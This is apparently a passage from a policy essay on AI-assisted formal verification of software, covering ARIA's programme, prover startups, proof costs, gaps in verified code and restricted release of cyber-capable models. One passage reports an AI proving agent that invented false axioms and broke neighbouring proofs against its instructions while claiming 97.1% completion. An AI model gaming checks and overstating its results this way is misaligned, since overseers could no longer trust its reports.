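| People and money | One non-profit for the machine learning | Several teams, including companies, with help to start new businesses |

The new plan closes the most dangerous channel but widens the other three. ARIA has also relaxed its controls. The 2025 calls required a review before each release, but Ammann's thesis makes open release of the toolkit the default and describes no such review. The thesis does set aside funding for research on governing the technology and limiting its harms. It also lists four open questions about the programme, but none is directly about whether the toolkit could speed up dangerous work elsewhere.

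### Whether to hurry, restrict or carry on regardless

ARIA has held versions of all three main positions on this question within about a year. In its 2025 calls, it treated an advanced prover as a dangerous technology that belonged in a closed institution. Dalrymple explained the cancellation by saying that general laboratories would develop most of the abilities anyway. In its 2026 call, ARIA argues for speed, because AI is making attacks cheaper and verified software could give defenders a lasting advantage.

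Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, was already urging defence companies and officials to move quickly in June 2025, when she ran an office at the American defence research agency DARPA. *DARPA convenes colloquium to advance rigorous cybersecurity techniques* (Daigle, 2025) reports that she told them to adopt "tried-and-true technology that is ready for widespread adoption." This carries little risk of speeding up attackers, because the tools already exist. ARIA now pays teams to push AI proof-writing further, which carries more risk.

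Even when ARIA favoured secrecy, it wanted a tightly governed organisation to build the prover before anyone else did. Someone more worried about misuse could argue that no public agency should pay for such a system. Strict secrecy also conflicts with the purpose of verified software, because users need to see the proofs.

The case for speed depends partly on the claim that attackers will gain these abilities anyway. Suppose attackers gain a new ability at time $t_A$, and defenders finish replacing the vulnerable software at a later time $t_D$. A programme brings the attackers' date forward by $a$ months and the defenders' date forward by $d$ months. The period of exposure changes from $t_D-t_A$ to

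$$(t_D-d)-(t_A-a)=(t_D-t_A)-(d-a)$$

The programme shortens the exposure if $d$ is larger than $a$. If it speeds up attackers by one month and defenders by six, the exposure is five months shorter. If the owners of old systems ignore the verified replacements, $d$ is close to zero, and even a small $a$ lengthens the exposure. Supporters of speed think $a$ is tiny because the general laboratories are moving so fast. Anyone who wants restrictions has to argue that $a$ is substantial or that defenders will be slow to benefit.

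### Would it have happened anyway?

Dalrymple's forecast about the model has held up well. ARIA's organisation would have worked from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. Google DeepMind's work on Signal, which used the general model Gemini, came more than a year before that period was due to end. A specialist team with £18 million might have had a better prover for a few months, but probably not for much longer.

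The forecast is less well tested for physical systems. Verifying a messaging library doesn't require a mathematical model of a power grid or a supply chain. ARIA had wanted its organisation to help write such models, and general laboratories may have less reason to do that work on their own initiative.

Private companies are also putting far more money into verification than ARIA offered. Cade Metz reports in the New York Times that Anthropic, OpenAI and several startups hope to use Lean to verify the world's software. Stanford professor Clark Barrett co-founded one of the startups, &Truth. Inc. Russia reports that &Truth has raised $70 million and wants to automate verification for every programming language.

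In August, &Truth hired a university researcher who, with colleagues, had built an AI tool to verify Signal's protocol. The tool took half a day and cost less than $500 to run, while three specialists had spent five months on a comparable project by hand. Her move shows how quickly a company can absorb academic work on verification.

Axiom, which began with mathematics, had about 20 employees when it raised $200 million in March at a valuation of $1.6 billion (The Indian Express, *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it*). Harmonic, the maker of Aristotle, has raised $295 million, according to Inc. Russia. Among smaller companies, Pramaana Labs raised $27 million to check AI answers against formal rules in fields such as tax and medicine (SiliconANGLE, *Pramaana Labs raises $27M to make AI prove its answers*, 2026), and Theorem raised $6 million to verify AI-written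 code (VentureBeat, *Theorem wants to stop AI written bugs before they ship*).

ARIA's £18 million is about $24 million at $1.33 to the pound. How large that is relative to these sums depends heavily on which one it is compared with.

| Compared with | Amount | ARIA's £18 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Planned 2026 investment by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | About $725 billion | 0.003% |
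| Money raised by Axiom, Harmonic, &Truth, Pramaana and Theorem | About $600 million | 4% |
| Xiaomi's reinforcement learning run for MiMo-V2.6 Pro | $2.6 million | More than 900% |

ARIA's contribution is negligible beside the $725 billion, which Tom's Hardware compiled from the companies' plans, and small beside the startups' funding, at 4%. The startups are a better comparison because most of the $725 billion pays for data centres that serve all kinds of customers, so it is a poor measure of spending on provers. But the last row shows that small budgets can still matter. ARIA's award would cover about nine repeats of Xiaomi's training run for a developer that already had the starting model and the staff.

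Commercial work on verification may speed up attacks more directly than ARIA's programme does. In October Harmonic extended Aristotle from mathematics to C programs and chip designs. Soni reports in *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* that researchers had recently used the technology to find critical bugs in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, which set off a worldwide rush to install fixes. Soni doesn't explain how much of the work Aristotle did. But the same ability could have helped an attacker find the bugs first, and Harmonic sells pay-per-use access to Aristotle.

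ARIA deserves little credit or blame for this industry. The startups mostly cite progress in AI mathematics as the reason for their plans, and investors can understand a perfect score in the Putnam competition more easily than a British funding call. ARIA's 2026 programme will do more to influence where people and money go if its teams found companies, as the agency hopes.

### How scarce are the tasks?

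A programme's budget is a poor measure of what it contributes by publishing tasks. A laboratory with billions of dollars may still lack good problems that its model can sometimes solve, and a small public project can supply them. The benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, for instance, contains 12,504 formal specifications. Dalrymple's remark that companies are eager for tasks is also hard to reconcile with the claim that public programmes make no difference. If frontier companies could easily make all the tasks they need, the toolkit would be much less useful to them.

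The shortage is ending in mathematics. In November Axiom announced that its agents had translated the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebra and geometry, into Lean. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that they turned about 7,654 pages into 16 million lines of checked code. Every theorem in a translation like this can serve as a training task, so a company that can translate mathematics on this scale has little need for problems from a public agency.

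Good specifications for real software are harder to produce in bulk. They took most of the effort in Google DeepMind's work on Signal. Metz notes that software is much messier than mathematics, so somebody first has to decide how a program should behave. ARIA's blue teams will publish specifications that a red team has tried to break, and these may be among the best available. If the programme noticeably affects other laboratories, it will probably be through these specifications.

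ARIA's specifications would help an attacker less than they would help a developer of provers. Training on the tasks may make a model better at finding flaws, but it gives the model no direct practice at writing exploits. OSS-Fuzz cases are closer to the work of an attacker and have been public for years, so ARIA's specifications are unlikely to be decisive for someone training a model to attack software.

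### Does practice at proofs improve a model at other things?

Published proof tasks would matter more if training on them also made general models better at unrelated work. Frontier companies would then have a reason to use them in bulk, and a programme for verified software would speed up AI development in general.

Axiom says its prover learned from mathematics and then scored highly on a standard test of software verification. Its investor Menlo Ventures claims that the model had no training on any software engineering concepts. Both companies have a financial interest in these claims. Even if the claims are accurate, proving mathematical theorems and verifying software are closely related skills here, since both kinds of proof use Lean. It doesn't follow that the model became better at ordinary programming or at attacking software.

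A comparison by Logical Intelligence (2026), one of Axiom's competitors, suggests that the benefit may be modest. On VeriSoftBench, a test of real software verification, the company reported 94% for its own agent Aleph, 69% for Aristotle and 65% for Gemini 3 Pro. This was in May, before Harmonic announced that Aristotle could verify C programs. If Aristotle had trained mostly on mathematics until then, that training put it only four points ahead of Gemini, a general model. The comparison is rough because the systems differ in many other ways and Logical Intelligence wants to sell Aleph.

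A better experiment would start with two copies of one general model and give both the same amount of further training. Lean proofs would replace a tenth of the ordinary tasks in one copy's training. Researchers would compare the copies on programming, science and exploit writing. The copy trained on proofs could do worse if the tasks the proofs replaced were more useful. Frontier companies would then have little reason to use many proof tasks.

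A funder could run a small version of this experiment before publishing a large collection of specifications. Xiaomi's experiment on the small Qwen model suggests the test need not be expensive. If a small model became noticeably better at writing exploits after training on the collection, the funder could hold back the tasks responsible or give them to defenders first.

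## Can defenders have the proofs without attackers having the prover?

Defenders can have the proofs without attackers having the prover, because nobody needs the prover to check a proof. A company could keep a dangerous prover on its own guarded machines and publish only verified programs with their specifications and proofs. The main difficulty is that a proof covers one version of a program, and most programs keep changing.

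### Publishing proofs and keeping the prover

On a small scale, projects already use proofs from commercial provers without having the provers themselves. In February 2026 Aleph, the prover from Logical Intelligence, used an automated account to submit two proofs about Plonky3 to a public code repository. Plonky3 is a toolkit for building cryptographic proof systems. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes the arrangement, in which Lean's kernel rechecks every proof. The project can keep using both proofs without a copy of Aleph.

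A Lean file can contain code that runs while Lean processes it, so recipients who recheck a proof from an untrusted prover should open the file only on an isolated machine. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, reported that such code could make the kernel accept a proof that 0 = 1. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since patched, that made Lean mark a bogus proof as correct. Bugs like these are another reason to use a separate checker.

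Publishing the proofs also lets rival developers train on them. A holder who worried about this might publish only evidence that Lean accepted the proofs. Zero-knowledge virtual machines run a program and produce a short cryptographic certificate that it ran correctly, which others can check without repeating the run. In principle, a holder could run Lean's checker inside one. This would probably be very slow for millions of lines of proof, and users would also have to trust the virtual machine.

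The strongest objection is that changed software needs new proofs. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* reports that code changes and tool updates "typically require plenty of proof repairs." If the prover's holder stops helping, the software's owners must either freeze the program or ship changes that nobody has proved safe. Defenders therefore need lasting access to some prover, though a weaker one may be enough for small repairs.

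Whoever runs the best prover decides whose software gets proofs first. The operator can refuse a customer, charge too much or favour its own products, though it can't get a false proof past a sound checker. It would also learn about flaws in its customers' programs before they fixed them, and an intelligence agency might find that knowledge very useful.

Opening the service to everyone would create a different problem, because a failed proof can reveal a flaw. An attacker could submit the source code of a popular browser, claim to maintain it, and ask for a proof that it is safe. If the service replied with a counterexample, the attacker would have a bug to exploit. If it said only that it had found no proof, the attacker would learn less, but could submit the browser piece by piece to see which pieces failed. The operator would have to check who was asking, which would give it even more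 say over who gets help. An independent body could reduce that power by deciding whose programs go first, for example by how many people depend on each one.

### What verification costs now

So far, defenders haven't needed a secret prover for this work. The SymCrypt study, a draft from September 2026, used general models that were available to anyone who paid. SymCrypt is the main cryptographic library in Windows. The study covers 16,680 lines of Rust. Less than half of that code is distributed with SymCrypt, and the rest is experimental. AI agents wrote about 125,000 lines of proof. Claude Opus 4.6 completed most of the proofs, and the researchers later switched to newer models.

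The researchers estimate the average cost at a few dollars per line of Rust, with large differences between algorithms and models. The cost is also falling, and seven hard proofs cost about 2.5 times as much with Claude Opus 4.8 as with Opus 5. Early in the project, the researchers took about six months to verify one layer of the encryption scheme ML-KEM. An agent can now formalise, write and verify a whole new algorithm in about a week, and human review then takes a few days.

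The work also found bugs. One was in a short function for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The function compares two lists and should return 0 if they differ. It combines the differences into a number $d$ between 0 and 65,535, which is 0 only if the lists match. For any other $d$, it returned the last byte of

$$\left\lfloor\frac{d-1}{256}\right\rfloor$$

This is 0 for $d$ up to 256 but 1 for $d=257$. The mistake could make the program return a value that depends on a secret. Dividing by 65,536 instead fixes the mistake, because the result is then 0 for every possible difference.

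To see what this price means for a large program, take the Linux kernel, which has roughly 40 million lines of code. At $3 a line, proving all of it would cost

$$40{,}000{,}000\times \$3=\$120\text{ million}$$

That is about 1% of the damage from NotPetya, a 2017 worm (a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer). *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the research organisation GovAI, puts that damage at about $10 billion.

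The real cost for Linux would be much higher, because most of it is in C. Rust's compiler, unlike C's, enforces strict rules about which part of a program may change a piece of data. Aeneas uses those rules to translate the Rust code into Lean functions that take in values and return values, so the proofs don't have to deal with memory.

C has no such rules. Suppose a C program stores 1 in the memory cell that `p` points to, stores 2 in the cell that `q` points to, and then reads the first cell again. It reads 1 if the cells are different and 2 if they are the same. A prover has to determine whether they are the same wherever it could matter, and also show that the program hasn't already freed the memory it is using. Rewriting Linux in Rust would only partly solve the problem, because Aeneas doesn't support raw pointers or code that runs several tasks at once, and a kernel uses both heavily.

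Comparing the amount of Lean per line of code allows a very rough adjustment to the Linux figure. The SymCrypt project has about 14 lines of Lean for each line of Rust, while SafeJIT needed about 75 for each line of C. If the cost rose in proportion, the Linux figure would be about $630 million, which a large company or a government could afford.

Expert time may be harder to find. SymCrypt's algorithms average a little under 2,000 lines each. If every 2,000 lines of Linux needed three days of review, the whole kernel would take 60,000 working days, or about 270 years of one person's work. This estimate assumes that each part of Linux has a written standard as precise as those for cryptography, but most parts don't.

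Two other projects report even larger savings, but on narrower comparisons. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes CryptoProver, the tool that took half a day to verify curve25519-dalek, a library that Signal relies on. The same work had taken three specialists five months. But CryptoProver started with a formal statement of what each public function must do and a trusted library of arithmetic facts, so it had to write only the specifications and proofs in between. The earlier proof may also have been in the model's training data, although the researchers stopped the model from looking it up.

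CryptoProver also verified an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher that had no earlier proof for the system to learn from. This is better evidence of its ability, though the proof doesn't cover the faster versions written for particular processors.

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) estimates that agents cut the human time for verification by a factor of 20 to 40. The estimate rests on one case, an implementation of FrodoKEM that took about six hours of supervision. A junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable implementation.

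Cheap proofs can also be wrong. An early version of CryptoProver ran for 52 hours, cost $1,452 and reported that it had proved 97.1% of the library. The researchers audited the result and found that 11 proofs rested on axioms the agent had made up, and 10 of those axioms were false for some inputs. Another five proofs broke the proofs of neighbouring modules.

The agent's instructions prohibited both, but no program enforced those prohibitions. A program did enforce the rule against changing the specification, and that rule held in all 451 rounds. Sun and colleagues then added automatic checks for the other rules. Anyone who receives a proof from an untrusted prover should likewise check which axioms it assumes, because the checker accepts axioms without proof.

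### What the proofs miss

Philipp's agents wrote and verified encryption code and network software in SPARK, a version of the language Ada designed for verification. The proof tool proved all 49,280 facts it had to, but the code still contained defects. For most modules, those facts only ruled out run-time errors such as overflows, and did not establish that the module computed the right answer.

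One defect was in SSH, a protocol for logging in to other computers securely. Each session key is a hash, or fingerprint, of several values joined together, and the agent swapped two of them:

$$\text{Standard: } \mathrm{Hash}(K\,\|\,H\,\|\,X\,\|\,id)\qquad\text{Agent: } \mathrm{Hash}(K\,\|\,X\,\|\,H\,\|\,id)$$

The swapped version causes no overflow, so every proof still succeeded. Two copies of the faulty program would have agreed on the same wrong key. The mistake appeared only when the program exchanged encrypted data with OpenSSH, a widely used implementation. Philipp doesn't report that this defect would have let an attacker in, but a similar mistake elsewhere could.

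The memory error in Lean's runtime shows that verified code can be correct even when the software it runs on has a bug. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that nearly 106 million test runs of lean-zip, the verified version of zlib, found no memory errors in the program's own code. This is strong evidence that verification works where people apply it.

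The attack on the runtime used a 156-byte file that claimed to contain an item of $2^{64}-1$ bytes. The runtime added 24 bytes for a header, and the sum overflowed:

$$(24+2^{64}-1)\bmod 2^{64}=23$$

The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes but was set to read far more data into them. The proofs had assumed that the runtime worked. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) lists a fix from 14 April that also turns similar overflows into crashes. The same tests also found a bug in lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had verified.

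Partial verification can also sound more complete than it is. In October 2025 the developers of SP1 Hypercube, a zero-knowledge virtual machine, announced that they and an outside team had verified 62 of its instructions. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, counts complete and correct proofs for 51. Some of the others had unfinished proofs or none. One theorem applied only if the same number was both 0 and 1, so it proved nothing. The specifications for four instructions described reading one byte instead of two or four.

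Gunton also describes a bug in an instruction that jumps to another part of a program. Under the standard, the instruction adds two numbers, sets the last binary digit of the sum to zero, and jumps to the result. SP1 left out the middle step. If the sum is 1,001, the program should jump to 1,000, but SP1 crashed. The theorem about this instruction assumed that the sum was already a multiple of four, so it didn't cover such cases. An attacker might have been able to use the bug to stop the service. The developers fixed it in a later release, but Gunton did not update the Lean proofs to match.

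| Mistake | How people found it |
|---|---|
| Swapped values in SSH keys | Connecting to another implementation |
| Overflow in Lean's runtime | Running generated inputs |
| Missing step in SP1's jump | Standard tests for the processor design |
| Empty theorem about SP1 | An audit with a language model |

Defenders who publish proofs still need ordinary tests and a careful reading of what the theorems assume. Both are much easier than writing the proofs, and people without access to the prover can do them.

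### One flaw now, or a proof later

An attacker needs only one flaw. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and its owners have a 99% chance of finding and repairing each one. If the chances are independent, the probability that they repair them all is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 37\%$$

The attacker still has a 63% chance that at least one flaw is left. A proof lowers that chance because it rules out every flaw of a certain kind, however clever the attacker. But it helps only once it is finished and people are running the verified version.

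Halstead and Righetti think better AI would favour attackers at first. It helps both sides find flaws, and it helps attackers write exploits and defenders write repairs, but it does much less to speed up the installation of those repairs. They guess that it takes two weeks to three months for 90% of users of widely used software to install a repair, though they found little recent data. They therefore expect a new model to increase the risk from worms for roughly that long.

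The later effect is less clear. Defenders could start to gain after 6 to 12 months, as new software that AI has checked before release replaces old software. Verified software will probably take longer, since someone has to write the specification first, and owners may have to replace a whole component instead of installing a patch.

Halstead and Righetti focus on "elite exploits", which work against widely used software, need no action by the victim and give the attacker a high level of control. They argue that writing one is by far the hardest part of making a destructive worm. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within about two months, attackers used them in WannaCry and NotPetya. Attackers who stole a prover that could write such exploits might cause widespread harm just as quickly.

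They also surveyed cybersecurity experts and experienced forecasters in 2025 and early 2026. They asked respondents to suppose that an open model without safeguards lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write an elite exploit in three months. The typical respondent thought this would roughly triple the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage within a year. Each round had only 17 to 21 respondents, so these figures are rough.

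Halstead and Righetti say it is hard to rule out that an open model at the level of Claude Mythos Preview would create that situation. GLM-5.3's score on ExploitBench doesn't settle whether GLM-5.3 already has, because the benchmark tests exploits of a browser's JavaScript engine, which an attacker can normally reach only if the victim opens a web page. Worms need exploits that work without any action by the victim.

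Actual harm has been smaller than these abilities might suggest, at least in the older evidence. Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) reports on a workshop of about fifty experts, who broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had been "incremental, not transformative." Criminals still made plenty of money from phishing, stolen passwords and known flaws, so they had little reason to change their methods. The workshop took place in July 2025, before models became good at writing exploits, so it isn't evidence of how much harm newer models have done. But many criminals probably still have little reason to change.

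Some participants expected attackers to rely more on deceiving people as AI helped defenders repair code. If so, verified software would prevent less harm than we might expect from the number of flaws it removes. The participants also thought that companies underinvest in security because they pay the whole cost but share the benefit with others. A company may therefore be slow to install verified software even if the proofs are free.

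Defenders can make worms much harder to write by verifying only a small part of all software. That part is the code an elite exploit needs a flaw in, which accepts data from strangers, runs with high privileges and is present on a huge number of machines. Verifying a million lines of it would cost about $16 million at the adjusted price for C, and this code would be a sensible place for the holder of a powerful prover to start.

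### What restricted release buys

Developers have begun to give defenders a head start by restricting their strongest models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public. In September OpenAI released a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests, and limited the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

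OpenAI had classed Astra's cyber abilities as "Critical", the higher of two levels in a list of developers' thresholds from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. A model with the first ability could probably also help find gaps in a proposed proof, so defenders have good reason to want access to it.

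The head start from Project Glasswing seems to have lasted a little under five months, if it ended when GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Halstead and Righetti asked survey respondents about a similar policy, in which trusted defenders get an unrestricted model four months before its weights become public. The typical respondent thought this would reduce the risk from worms, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Several doubted that four months was long enough.

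Their doubt seems reasonable. If users take two weeks to three months to install a repair, defenders have only one to three and a half months to find the flaw and fix it. That is enough time for many individual repairs. At the SymCrypt project's recent pace of roughly ten days per algorithm, one team could also verify three to ten components of that size in that time, but verifying an operating system would take far longer.

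Keeping the weights private and training the model to refuse harmful requests could protect people for longer. Respondents thought this would reduce the risk too, but mainly by stopping less skilled attackers. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers' thresholds also focus on such attackers and generally include little about skilled, well-funded groups. Those groups are the most able to steal the weights or build a comparable model.

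The value of a head start depends on what defenders do with it. If they use the model only to hunt for bugs, a stronger model may find more in the same code a few months later. A sound proof that a program never writes outside its memory remains valid against the stronger model, as long as the program and the systems beneath it still behave as the proof assumes. Bug hunting helps more software right away, so defenders need both. But the holder of a restricted model could do more lasting good by using some of its computing time to write proofs for the most exposed code.

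Like a patch, a verified replacement can show attackers what was wrong with the old version, so the holder should give the software's maintainers time to distribute the new version before publishing the proofs. This is hard for open-source projects because they usually develop their code in public. They would need a private way to prepare the release, and many small projects don't have one.

A restricted programme can also leave out the people who most need help. A large software company is an obvious partner, but a volunteer who maintains a small library may never hear about the programme, even if thousands of products depend on that library. The model's developer could verify the library without giving the volunteer access to the model. But the volunteer would still have to check the specification and accept the new code, and somebody would have to repair the proofs each time the code changed.
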